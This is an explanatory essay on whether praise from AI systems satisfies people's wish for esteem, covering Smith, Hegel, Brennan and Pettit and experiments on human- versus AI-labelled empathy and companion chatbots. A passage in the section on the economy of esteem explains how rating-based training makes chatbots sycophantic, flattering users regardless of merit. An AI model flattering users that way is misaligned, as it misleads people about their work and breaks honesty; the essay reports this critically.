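# AI systems as a new audience whose approval people seek

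## What esteem is and why the audience matters

Esteem is a favourable judgement of a person's qualities or conduct. People go to some trouble to win it, an observation that Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, trace from Plato and Cicero to Kant and Hegel. For most of history, people could seek esteem only from other people or from a god they believed in. Now chatbots praise the work that people paste into them. Companion AIs, which are chatbots used for friendship, romance or emotional support, compliment users on their kindness or courage. AI evaluators grade essays and rank job applicants. Does this approval satisfy the wish for esteem, displace the esteem of other people, or change what people want? The answers depend largely on how much it matters who the judge is, a question philosophers debated long before computers existed.

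Suppose Ruth shows a draft of her short story to a chatbot, to her oldest friend, and to a man from her writing group who has twice beaten her to the same small prize and hopes to do so again. All three tell her, in nearly the same words, that the dialogue is sharp and the ending works. Most people would guess that the three compliments affect her differently.

Part of the difference is that Ruth has received more than esteem. She has also had attention, which esteem requires, but the rival could have read every line closely and still thought the story poor. Her friend has given her affection as well. Brennan, in *Self-esteem and social esteem* (2020), distinguishes affection from esteem by the reasons each needs. A person can love or like someone without being able to say why, but something has gone wrong if they admire someone or hold them in contempt and can give no reason. Esteem is about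 something in particular, such as Ruth's ear for dialogue, and it has to fit its object.

Researchers use the term "esteem support" for messages that validate a person and recognise their strengths. A friend who tells Ruth after a rejection letter that she has always been a good writer gives her esteem support, perhaps without having formed any view of the story. The chatbot's reply also has the form of esteem support, whether or not any judgement lies behind it. Brennan distinguishes praise, which is an action, from esteem, which is an attitude. Anyone can feign esteem by praising someone, but nobody can esteem a person who they believe does not deserve it. In experiments, researchers can record praise and people's reactions to it much more easily than they can record esteem.

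### Praise and praiseworthiness

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely". They want praise, and they also want to deserve it, even if it never comes. Smith thought the wish to deserve praise was the stronger of the two in any well-formed mind, which enjoys praise mainly as evidence that it is deserved. Groundless praise gives "no solid joy". Someone who applauds us for a thing we did not do "applauds not us, but another person", and Smith thought this should embarrass us more than criticism would.

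The judge therefore matters most where people cannot judge for themselves. Smith held that other people's opinions matter to us in proportion to our own uncertainty. A young poet can hardly ever be sure that a poem is beautiful, so the opinion of friends and the public delights him or hurts him deeply. Racine was so disgusted by the cool reception of his *Phaedra* that he resolved to write no more for the stage. Mathematicians can check their own proofs. Smith had heard that the public neglected Newton's *Principia* for several years, and he doubted that this disturbed Newton for even a quarter of an hour. Ruth writes fiction, so like the poets she can hardly ever be sure that her work is good.

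On this account, Ruth needs a judge whose approval proves something. Smith imagined a man who bribes every judge in the court. The man may win his lawsuit, but the unanimous verdict cannot assure him that he was in the right. By the same reasoning, the rival's compliment is valuable to Ruth because he had a motive to withhold it. Her friend's is less valuable because the friend would probably have been kind about a worse story. The value of the chatbot's compliment depends on how much she can learn from it about the draft. But Smith also asked why anyone would bribe a judge, and answered that people want to win as well: praise is of "some consequence upon its own account". So he allowed that a person could enjoy praise that proves nothing, though he thought such a person weak.

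Brennan thinks that Smith underrated this side of human nature, for two reasons. First, the sincerity of praise can matter more to us than its accuracy. If a colleague criticises your seminar paper in private and then gushes about it over drinks, you can take no pleasure in the gushing. But if the colleague sincerely admires the paper and only you have noticed a serious flaw in it, you may well enjoy the admiration even though you know it is mistaken. Second, Brennan cites Munger and Harris (1989), who observed whether women in New York public toilets washed their hands. About 40 per cent did so when alone and 80 per cent when somebody else was present, although a woman who wanted above all to be clean would wash either way.

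The hand-washing figures are good evidence that being watched changes conduct. They are weaker evidence about esteem in the positive sense, since the women were presumably avoiding a stranger's disgust and had little hope of her admiration. They also count against the view that only special judges matter, because the observer was a stranger.

### Recognition from someone one does not recognise

Hegel thought the value of recognition depended almost entirely on the standing of whoever gave it. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), he argued that a self-conscious being becomes certain of itself only when another self-conscious being acknowledges it, and that the acknowledgement must be mutual. "Action from one side only would be useless," he wrote. In his story, two such beings meet, each wanting the other to recognise it as free, and they fight, each staking its life. If one dies, the survivor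 has nobody to recognise him. If one surrenders out of fear of death, he becomes a bondsman and the other becomes his master. The bondsman works for the master and defers to him, but the master regards him as a dependent creature without a mind of his own, so the deference comes from someone whose opinion the master has already discounted. Hegel called the resulting recognition "one-sided and unequal".

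Ruth can dismiss her chatbot, restart it, or tell it to be harsher or kinder. If she does not regard it as anyone in particular, Hegel's argument implies that its praise cannot make her surer of herself. The parallel is imperfect because the bondsman was always a person, whom the master could have freed and then met as an equal. Philosophers have not settled whether a chatbot can give recognition at all, and Ruth cannot settle the question by treating hers more politely.

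Saunders (2025), in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, points out that even among masters, the argument applies only to those who wanted recognition from an equal to begin with. Frantz Fanon described colonial masters who wanted work from their slaves and laughed at what the slaves thought. A master who does want recognition can get it from other masters, an objection Saunders takes from Allen Wood. The philosopher Robert Brandom compares the master to a celebrity who despises his admirers and so cannot respect himself on the strength of their admiration. Saunders replies that such a celebrity need only find another celebrity who shares his scorn for the crowd.

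Both replies also apply to chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix the commas in a letter isn't seeking recognition, so they lose nothing if they don't get it. Someone with a good writing group already has recognition and can enjoy a chatbot's compliments as an extra. Hegel's argument is strongest for a person who wants recognition and can't find it anywhere else.

### Why nobody can sell esteem

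Brennan and Pettit use economics to ask who supplies esteem and on what terms. *The Economy of Esteem* (2004) argues that people compete for esteem but cannot trade it. Their earlier paper explains that this is because an evaluation is an involuntary response to how its object appears. I can choose whether to read your story, but once I have read it I cannot choose to think it good. If the rival offered to admire Ruth's story in return for her vote on some committee, she would know he was not offering real admiration.

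People can, however, trade substitutes for esteem. They can give attention to work someone wants noticed, testify to its merits, or lend some of their own standing by association, as a Nobel laureate does by inviting a younger colleague to collaborate. Even these lose much of their value in an open bargain, because everyone can see the motive for the praise and has reason to doubt its sincerity.

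Esteem is also scarce, in the sense that it becomes harder to earn as more people try to earn it. This is because people judge one another against a baseline, which is roughly how others of the same kind behave, although admiring one person doesn't use up admiration for others. If most dog owners clean up after their dogs, doing so wins little credit and failing to do so attracts contempt. But a householder who sweeps the pavement outside the house when hardly anyone else does will be admired by the neighbours. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (Frank and Pettit, 2018) adds that honesty earns a monk almost no esteem but earns a politician a good deal.

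This leads to the idea of an "intangible hand", which influences people through their wish to be thought well of, as the invisible hand of the market does through material gain and the iron hand of the law does through penalties. When people share standards and can see how others behave, conduct they value earns esteem and conduct they despise earns disesteem. People adjust their behaviour in response, often without anyone deliberately enforcing the standards. Frank and Pettit illustrate this with recycling. The first households to recycle earned admiration for their trouble. As more joined in, recycling earned less admiration, but by then it had become shameful not to recycle, and shame kept the practice going. They call the example somewhat speculative and give no data on what recyclers felt. The mechanism need not serve the public either, since wanting the esteem of other thieves can make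 someone a better thief.

Brennan and Pettit consider an objection from the social theorist Jon Elster, that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". If people see that someone is kind only to be admired, they stop admiring the kindness. Brennan and Pettit reply that this applies much more to virtues than to skills. A pianist who is plainly showing off still demonstrates that she can play. Similarly, Ruth's dialogue is no less sharp if she is desperate to impress her writing group.

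Praise from a chatbot fits this economy badly because it takes almost no effort to produce and gets no harder to obtain when a million other people ask for it too. The praise may also depend on things other than the quality of the work, because of how developers train these systems.

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then tunes it using human ratings. Paid raters, or users pressing a thumbs-up button, mark the answers they prefer. In a common version of the method, a separate model learns to predict those marks, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. People rate accuracy and clarity well, but they also tend to favour answers that agree with them or flatter them. Over many comparisons, even a modest bias of this kind pushes the chatbot towards agreement and praise, whether or not the user has earned it. Researchers call this tendency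 sycophancy. It can arise without anyone intending it, and its strength varies between models because developers can train against it. In Brennan and Pettit's terms, the ratings resemble a hidden exchange in which the chatbot gives praise because praise won approval during training, even though the chatbot need not want anything.

### Standing among the people one knows

Sociometer theory, which Mark Leary and his colleagues proposed in the 1990s, offers one explanation of why people want esteem. It describes self-esteem as a gauge of social acceptance. Self-esteem falls when there are signs that other people may exclude a person, and this feels unpleasant, which prompts the person to try to regain acceptance. A chatbot cannot exclude a user from anything the user depends on, so its praise should not raise self-esteem if the gauge is accurate. But the gauge can be wrong, and if warm words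 alone are enough to raise self-esteem, it may hardly matter where they come from.

The sociologist Robert Merton studied whose opinions matter to people. A person's reference group consists of the people whose judgement they care about and with whom they compare themselves. Merton drew on wartime surveys of American soldiers. Men in the air corps, where promotion was common, were less satisfied with their chances of promotion than men in the military police, where it was rare. The airmen were comparing themselves with other airmen, many of whom had already been promoted.

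In *The Local Ladder Effect* (2011), Anderson, Kraus and colleagues tested how much this local standing matters to happiness. They measured sociometric status, the respect and admiration a person has in face-to-face groups, which is close to esteem. Their first study covered 80 students in 12 groups, such as sororities and officer-training units, and measured standing by combining members' ratings of each other, self-ratings and a count of leadership posts. Students one standard deviation higher in standing were, on average, 0.35 standard deviations higher in well-being, compared with 0.02 for family income. Among 315 American adults recruited online, standing still predicted well-being after controlling for income, education, gender, ethnicity and extraversion, and feelings of acceptance and power mediated the link. The researchers also followed 116 business students from just before graduation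 until nine months after. The students' well-being rose or fell with their standing as they moved from classmates to colleagues.

These are correlations, and outside the student groups people rated their own standing, so cheerful people may have assumed that others admired them. An experiment with 228 adults partly addresses this problem. The researchers asked some participants to compare themselves with people who had no respect or influence in their groups, and others to compare themselves with people who had a great deal. The first group reported higher well-being than the second. The same exercise with wealth, education and jobs made no difference. The experiment measured only how people felt just after a short exercise, so it doesn't show what a lasting change in standing would do. But no one's actual standing had changed, which suggests that believing oneself respected may be what lifts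 well-being. If so, a chatbot that encourages this belief might provide some of the benefit of being respected by a group.

Experiments often report the size of such differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. For example, in the same experiment, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder. Those who had looked down averaged 6.23 and those who had looked up averaged 5.19, with a standard deviation of about 1.92, so *d* = (6.23 − 5.19) / 1.92, or about 0.54. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.54 means that the average member of the higher group scores above roughly 70 per cent of the lower group. With a *d* of 0.2 the figure is 58 per cent, a difference that is hard to notice in any one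 person.

### Three views of the audience

These arguments support different expectations about how AI approval will affect people. On the any-audience view, people want approval and any evaluator can satisfy them by giving it. The hand-washers lend this view some support, since they responded to a stranger. On the fixed-audience view, people want approval only from certain judges, so an AI's approval won't satisfy them. Hegel's master is the extreme case. On the shifting-audience view, people also want approval from certain judges, but experience and belief can change who those judges are. People do join new reference groups and leave old ones.

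The views differ on three things that researchers can observe. The first is the label effect, which is the difference in how people respond to the same message when it is credited to a person rather than an AI. The second is displacement, a fall in how much people seek or value esteem from other people because an AI supplies a substitute. The third is what happens over weeks or months of exposure.

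| View | Label effect | Displacement | Repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-audience | Little or none | Likely, since AI approval is cheap and always available | People go on accepting approval from any source |
| Fixed-audience | Approval from a person counts for more | None: the want for human esteem is as strong as before | The label effect persists |
| Shifting-audience | Depends on what people believe about AI | Grows if AI comes to count as a judge | The label effect shrinks or widens with experience |

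In practice, the predictions are harder to tell apart. Someone who wants approval from any source may still discount a chatbot's compliment because it compliments everybody, which would look like a preference for human judges. Someone who cares only what her friends think may see less of them because the chatbot is entertaining. That would look like displacement of esteem, even though she has only lost time with them. A single session can reveal a label effect, but it cannot show whether a person's audience is fixed or has not shifted yet.

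"Changing what people want" can also mean several different things. Suppose that after six months Ruth shows her drafts mostly to the chatbot. She may have changed only her source of approval, because the chatbot answers at midnight and her friend doesn't. In that case, she would go back to her friend if her friend had more free evenings. Or her reference group may have changed, so that she now relies on the chatbot's verdict to decide whether a story is any good, and her friend's praise no longer lifts her much. Or her wanting (the drive to seek an experience again) may have separated from her liking (the pleasure the experience gives), as happened in a four-week experiment with relationship-seeking AI. Ruth would then open the chat more often and enjoy it less.

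Ruth would send about as many messages in all three cases, so a researcher couldn't tell the cases apart by counting them. The researcher would have to offer her both readers on equal terms, see which she chose, and ask her afterwards how the praise had felt.

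## The same words credited to a person or to an AI

A simpler experiment tests for the label effect by changing only the stated source of a message. Most researchers who have run it with chatbots studied sympathy or friendship. Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, came closer to studying esteem by giving people verdicts on their own character.

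### Verdicts on character

Their 40 participants, most of them women in their early twenties, each met a stranger in the laboratory, and the two introduced themselves on camera using five set questions. The researchers then announced three judges: the stranger, ChatGPT and "AICA-2", supposedly a new AI capable of conscious processing. Both AIs had supposedly analysed a transcript of the recording. The researchers had made up AICA-2, and none of the three judged anything.

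In the test, an adjective describing a trait appeared on a screen for one second. A coloured circle then showed whether the judge's evaluation of the participant on that trait was positive, neutral or negative. Each judge appeared to give 60 of these evaluations, but they were random, and the mix of good and bad was the same for all three judges.

Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response to each circle. A single response is hard to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so the researchers averaged over many trials. They compared two parts of the averaged signal. The early posterior negativity is a dip in voltage towards the back of the head, which they measured between 270 and 370 milliseconds after the circle appeared. It grows when something catches a person's attention. The late positive potential is a rise in voltage near the top of the head, measured between 400 and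 1,000 milliseconds. It accompanies slower processing, such as evaluating something and relating it to oneself.

The stranger's verdicts drew a larger late response than ChatGPT's (*d* = 0.38) or AICA-2's (*d* = 0.28). They also drew a larger early response than ChatGPT's, but the difference was small (*d* = 0.18) and appeared only over the left side of the head. AICA-2's verdicts drew an early response about as large as the stranger's.

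Participants who rated AICA-2 as more conscious relative to ChatGPT also tended to show a larger early response to it (an absolute correlation of 0.43). This may mean that believing an evaluator has a mind changes how people respond to its verdict. But the researchers had not preregistered the analysis, the late response showed no such link, and a sample of 40 is small for a correlation. The belief was also weak, as participants rated AICA-2 only slightly more conscious than ChatGPT (*d* = 0.37) and the stranger far above both.

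At the end, participants rated how pleasant and how arousing each judge's verdicts had been. They found the stranger's verdicts more arousing than ChatGPT's (*d* = 0.55) but no more pleasant. They rated praise as more pleasant than criticism from all three judges, and the size of that gap did not reliably depend on the judge. Praise also drew a larger late brain response than criticism, whichever judge had supposedly sent it. So people paid more attention to a human verdict but showed no sign of enjoying human praise more, though neither brain response measures reward.

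The result on pleasure deserves some caution. Average ratings were higher for the human judge, as the researchers had predicted, and a sample of 40 could easily miss a modest difference. Participants also gave these ratings from memory, after the last of 180 circles. They had met the human judge in person but had only read about the two AI systems, though Peters and colleagues point out that earlier experiments found stronger brain responses to human feedback even when participants never met a human sender. Related work found that people process identical human feedback differently depending on how expert they think the sender is, which suggests that being human is only one of the qualities that make a judge's feedback matter to people.

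### Sympathy from a person and from a machine

The largest body of evidence on the label effect concerns empathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that another participant was writing it and told the others that an AI was.

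People who thought a person had written their reply rated it as more empathic (*d* = 0.34). The average rating in the human-label group was higher than about 63 per cent of the ratings in the AI-label group. The gap was somewhat wider (*d* = 0.43) on a measure that averaged three items: mutual warmth, a shared sense of uplift, and mutual trust and respect. Respect, the closest of these to esteem, was only part of one item.

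*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a course project, repeated the experiment with 272 people and a newer model. The label effect on empathy persisted with the newer model and, at 0.47, was a little larger than in the original. But participants who knew that an AI had written the reply still rated its empathy above 8 out of 10 on average, so the label removed only a small part of what they valued.

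The size of the effect depended on what the reply offered. In one of their later studies, Rubin and colleagues had the model write some replies that emphasised understanding the participant's feelings and others that emphasised sharing those feelings or caring about the participant. According to a summary from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were credited to a person or an AI, but the label mattered for the other replies. Zhao found a similar pattern.

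This makes sense if people treat some sentences as reports about the sender. "I'm so sorry, my heart aches for you" is true only if the sender feels that way, while the accuracy of "You were hurt because she had promised to come" doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Among participants who thought a person had replied, those who believed that the person had used AI help found the reply less empathic and less supportive, although nobody had suggested this to them. (Zhao's smaller sample showed no reliable effect of this kind.) Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warned in the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that once people assume every message is AI-generated, they may stop believing that any are sincere. If so, chatbots could lower the value of human approval even if nobody sought approval from a chatbot. For example, a novelist who gets a warm email about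 her book might wonder whether the sender had read it or had asked a chatbot to write the email.

Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. About 40 per cent were willing to wait up to two years for the human, Nautilus reported, though this is a stated preference and people can overstate how long they would wait. Those who chose the human expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely, while those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some people chose to wait just to have a human read their story, without getting a reply, so they wanted a person's attention and could not have been seeking praise.

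These studies did not measure esteem. Someone who receives sympathy after describing a bereavement has not been admired. The studies show that people value some kinds of response more from a person than from an AI, even when the response is the same, but they don't show whether admiration is one of those kinds.

### Choosing people and preferring what the machine wrote

People and chatbots write differently in everyday life. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) kept that difference instead of using the same words for both. In the first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a reply from one of two decks of cards, labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". The labels were accurate, as undergraduate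 research assistants had written the "HUMAN" replies and ChatGPT had written the "AI" ones.

Participants chose the human deck more often, but they rated the AI deck's replies more highly on a set of questions that included whether the reply made them feel validated, which is one part of esteem support. They also thought the AI's replies showed more effort. The researchers found this pattern across four studies. In one of them, the human replies were the best from earlier work, and trained crisis responders had written some of them. People rated only the replies they had picked, so most of the AI's ratings came from people who picked it often and may have liked AI to begin with.

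An earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested the effects of words and labels separately by giving people replies from a human or an AI, each labeled either correctly or incorrectly. The AI's words made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, these effects roughly cancelled out and people felt equally heard by the human and the AI, as Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. An average person competing with a chatbot to comfort someone therefore has the advantage of being known to be human, but may lose it by writing a worse message.

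### Good news and new acquaintances

People seem to care less whether a response comes from a person or an AI when they are sharing good news. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn asked 801 people, across two versions of their first study, to share good news with a partner they believed was either a human or a chatbot. The partner was either supportive or less so. The partner's response affected how people felt afterwards, but believing the partner was human rather than a chatbot made no difference.

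This result seriously challenges the idea that approval has to come from a person. Good news is often an achievement, and an enthusiastic reply to it is closer to esteem than condolences are. With 801 people, the researchers would very probably have detected a label effect as large as the one Rubin and colleagues found, but they might have missed a much smaller one. They also measured how people felt after the conversation, which may differ from what people think of the response.

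In the second study, 201 people either had a supportive conversation with ChatGPT or talked to a less supportive human. Those who talked to ChatGPT felt more social connection. This comparison gives the chatbot an advantage, but many people face a similar choice. Someone with exciting news late at night may have a chatbot that asks questions about it and a flatmate who shows little interest. Folk's thesis, *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?* (2021), similarly reports that a highly responsive chatbot did better than a less responsive human on rapport and mood.

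In a third study, with 401 people, the benefits of talking to a chatbot rather than a human appeared to shrink when the chatbot claimed too much humanity. Comments in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a small study of a stress-management chatbot, suggest why. One user complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Others were less bothered, and one called a message kind while knowing it was automated.

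Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), studied the first 15 minutes of getting to know someone. German students exchanged written answers to increasingly personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friend. Their partner's answers came from one of six real people or one of six students made up by a language model. The participants then rated how close they felt to their partner, using nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

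In their second study, with 334 students, those who believed they were talking to a human averaged 4.17 on this scale, and those who believed they were talking to an AI averaged 3.72. The standard deviation was about 1.84, so *d* is roughly 0.25. People still formed some bond with a partner they thought was an AI, since closeness rose by about 1.0 points during the conversation, compared with 1.2 when they thought the partner was human.

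The words mattered at least as much as whether they were credited to a person or to an AI. When everyone in the first study believed that the partner was human, the AI's answers to the personal questions made participants feel closer to the partner than real people's answers did (4.48 against 3.85). The students the AI invented revealed more about themselves and their feelings. Real people may hold back with a stranger because a stranger can mock them or repeat what they said.

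Kleinert and colleagues also found that people wrote less to a partner labelled as AI, about 182 words in total against 198, and that those who wrote more felt closer to their partner. Part of the label effect may therefore come from participants expecting less of the conversation and putting less effort into it. The study cannot establish this, since feeling close to a partner may instead lead people to write more.

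However, the partner's answers could not contain any approval of the participant, because the researchers had collected them all before the experiment began and used the same ones whatever the participant wrote. The students' feelings were a response to someone else's confidences, which included no compliments.

### Support from something that does not judge

So far the AI label has either made things worse or made no difference. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found that it can also help. People who confide in another person risk the listener thinking less of them. Raveendhran and Foulk reasoned that people would worry less about this with an AI, because they do not expect it to have feelings or motives towards them. In a pilot survey, 199 American workers rated humans' capacity to judge others negatively at 6.20 out of 7 and AI's at 3.76. They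 rated the capacity for empathy at 6.41 for humans and 2.69 for AI.

In the first of six experiments, 600 people imagined that they worked in a university bookshop and had arrived half an hour late because of roadworks. They heard a recording of a rude supervisor who would not listen to their explanation. They then wrote about the encounter to a co-worker or to an AI, and everyone heard the same comforting recording in reply. Those who wrote to the AI were less afraid that the listener had judged them (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale, *d* = 0.44), less anxious (*d* = 0.57) and less stressed (*d* = 0.37). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline. The stranger caused as much worry as the co-worker, so the worry did not depend on having to face the person at work the next day.

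The result was weaker in real conversations. In the third experiment, 448 people described a bad encounter they had had and received one message back from a live person or a chatbot. The chatbot again aroused less fear of judgement (*d* = 0.43), but the two groups did not differ in mood, anxiety or stress. Raveendhran and Foulk report an indirect effect, in which the chatbot was associated with less fear, and less fear with feeling better. Such an effect can exist without an overall difference if something else about the human replies made up for the fear they caused. But people rated their fear and mood at the same time, and someone who feels wretched for other reasons may well imagine that others disapprove.

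The remaining experiments concerned expectations. In the fourth, 499 people had a live conversation with the same chatbot, but the researchers told half of them that it was a trained person on a support hotline. Participants then rated the support's empathy on a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected". Those told they were talking to an AI gave an average rating of 72, compared with 65 among those told it was a person (*d* = 0.28). In the fifth, with 294 people and the same deception, those who knew they were talking to an AI also rated the support as more effective (*d* = 0.33). The sixth experiment used real human helpers. People rated human and AI support as about equally effective, and only the indirect effect through expectations remained.

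This result is compatible with Rubin and colleagues' because the two teams asked different questions. Both gave people AI-written comfort labeled as coming from a person or an AI, and one found that the human label helped while the other found that the AI label did. A reply can far exceed people's low expectations of an AI and still seem less empathic than the same reply from a person.

The effectiveness questions also favoured the AI for reasons that have little to do with expectations of empathy. Participants rated whether they could "really count on this form of support" after bad encounters. A chatbot will still be available next week, but a particular hotline worker may not be. In the fifth experiment, participants thought the AI was more likely to help with future problems, and this difference (*d* = 0.52) was larger than the difference in effectiveness.

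### Flattery and exclusion by older computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people treat computers as social partners even while insisting that it would be silly to do so. *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested this with praise. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a task. Some received praise they believed was sincere, some received neutral feedback, and others received flattery they knew the computer gave regardless of how well they did.

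The flattered participants were happier than those who received neutral feedback. They also rated the computer, the interaction and their own performance more highly. Their responses were similar to those of participants who received sincere praise.

If that is right, Smith was too optimistic in thinking that only weak people enjoy groundless praise. These participants knew the praise was groundless, and it still improved their opinion of their work. Sycophancy in a modern chatbot is harder to detect, because a reply that refers to the details of someone's draft seems to depend on the draft.

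The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, though. Its 41 participants were split into three groups of about 14, which is enough to reliably detect only very large differences. Participants may have found flattery considerably less satisfying than sincere praise without the researchers noticing. The experiment also didn't include a human flatterer. Fogg and Nass concluded that computer flattery works like human flattery by comparing their results with earlier psychological research, so they did not test the label effect.

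Zadro, Williams and Richardson made the corresponding comparison for rejection in *How low can you go?* (2004), using Cyberball, an online game in which players throw a ball to one another. In the usual version, according to Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*, included players get the ball about a third of the time, while excluded players get it once or twice at the start and then never again. A few minutes of exclusion is enough to lower people's self-esteem and their sense of belonging, control and meaning.

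Zadro and her colleagues convinced some participants in a game that they were playing against a computer. Being left out by the computer hurt about as much as being left out by people, though the researchers had expected it to hurt less.

In the terms of sociometer theory, the gauge fell even though no person had rejected anyone. That supports the any-audience view, at least for bad news and in the first few minutes. A machine's acceptance might still not raise self-esteem as readily as its rejection lowers it. A gauge that exists to warn of exclusion might well react to false alarms and ignore false reassurance, because missing a real rejection would do more harm than worrying about an imaginary one.

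### Why the results differ

The studies measured such different things that their effect sizes are only loosely comparable, but the direction of each is clear.

| Study | What people received | Effect of crediting it to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Random verdicts on their traits | Less arousing (*d* = 0.55 for ChatGPT); no reliable difference in pleasantness |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | A reply to an emotional experience | Less empathic (*d* = 0.34) |
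| Folk and colleagues, first study | A response to good news | No detectable difference in feelings |
| Kleinert and colleagues, second study | A stranger's personal answers | Less closeness (*d* about 0.25) |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, first study | Comfort after a supervisor's rudeness | Less fear of being judged (*d* = 0.44) |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, fifth study | A supportive conversation | Seems more effective (*d* = 0.33) |

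The kind of message explains some of the disagreement. The finding that the label matters for shared feeling and care, but hardly for understanding, suggests how the label might affect praise. Suppose Ruth's chatbot tells her that a line of dialogue gives away the ending too early. She can check that against the page, and it makes little difference who noticed. If the chatbot says that it was moved, or that it admires her, the remark is about the chatbot, and she has to decide whether it can feel such things. This is roughly Brennan's distinction between praise and esteem. A chatbot's praise could keep most of its value as information about the work but lose most of it as evidence that someone thinks well of her.

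This explanation doesn't fit good news very well. An excited response to someone's promotion also seems to express shared feeling, so Folk and colleagues should have found a label effect, but they didn't. People with good news may mainly want a chance to talk about it, which a partner who asks the right questions provides. Or they may already be happy and need less care. The published experiments can't separate these possibilities, because they varied the occasion, the partner's behaviour and the questions all at once.

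Whether people compare the two sources directly also matters. Wenger and colleagues offered people a choice between a human and an AI, and they chose the human. Raveendhran and Foulk gave each person only one source, and people judged it against what they expected from a source of that kind. Both results can be true of the same person, who may be pleased with a chatbot but would still have chosen a friend if one had been free. But comparison cannot be the whole explanation, because each participant in Rubin's first study also saw only one reply, and replies labeled as human still did better.

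Low expectations make it easy for an AI to impress, but Kleinert's students, who wrote shorter answers to an AI, may have got less from the conversation because they expected less. These expectations are also likely to change. Raveendhran and Foulk collected the data for their first two experiments in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when few participants could have had a fluent conversation with a machine. People who talk to chatbots every day may be harder to surprise, and Raveendhran and Foulk say the effects they observed may shrink if expectations shift with experience.

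The belief that there is a mind behind the words is the hardest of these influences to assess. Some reactions seem not to require it, since flattery and exclusion by computers affected people who had no reason to think the computers had minds. But the belief does seem to matter for care, and perhaps for attention if the early brain response to AICA-2 is replicated in a larger sample. On the shifting-audience view, the label effect should then shrink as people come to think of AI systems as conscious. A four-week experiment found that exposure can encourage this belief.

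Such a shift would have a drawback for users, because people who believe an AI can admire them will also believe it can despise them. Participants in Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments were comfortable partly because they assumed the listener formed no opinion, and Raveendhran and Foulk warn that making AI too humanlike could bring back the fear of judgement. Ruth can show a chatbot her worst draft without embarrassment because she thinks nobody is there. If she came to value its praise as she values her rival's, she would probably start tidying the draft first.

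## Companion chatbots over days and weeks: loneliness and self-esteem

Most experiments on the label effect end within minutes, so they measure only people's immediate reactions to kind words. People may talk to companion AI every evening for months, and they could enjoy every conversation without being any better off. Some researchers have therefore run trials in which people talk to a chatbot daily for five days to four weeks. Most of these trials measured loneliness, and a couple also measured self-esteem.

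Loneliness and a lack of esteem can occur separately. For example, a surgeon whom every colleague admires may still hate eating dinner alone each night. The usual questionnaire, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, covers how often people feel left out, lack companionship or feel that nobody knows them well, but not whether others think highly of them. Loneliness is still relevant because if a chatbot's approval could replace approval from friends, people who received it daily should feel less lonely.

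### A supportive chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many had just left their friends and families. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, one group wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Another texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, and the third texted a chatbot called Sam.

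The researchers tried to make Sam an ideal friend. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that they drew on decades of research into what makes a friend supportive. They instructed Sam to validate students' feelings, ask follow-up questions and respond to good news with encouragement. Sam used emojis and had a memory, so it could bring up a barbecue that a student had mentioned three days earlier. Much of this resembles esteem support.

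Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2 per cent both among those who used a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that Sam might help as much as a random student. Sam, which Li called a "digital painkiller", reduced negative mood compared with journaling but did not increase positive mood.

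Students sent Sam roughly as many messages as other students sent their human partners, about eight to ten a day. The researchers also used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and it rated Sam considerably higher than the human partners on empathy and engagement.

After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week and told students they could continue. Only 3 per cent of the journaling group did so, compared with 14 per cent of those who chatted with Sam and 33 per cent of the human pairs. About a third of the pairs also exchanged contact details. This suggests that students wanted more of the human conversations, but good manners may explain part of the gap, since people worry less about offending Sam than about ignoring a classmate's message.

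### Giving as well as receiving

Li suspects that Sam failed because students could do nothing for it. They expressed much less empathy towards Sam than other students did towards their human partners. With a chatbot, she said, "you never have the chance to give something back", and it is the exchange of support that makes people feel they matter.

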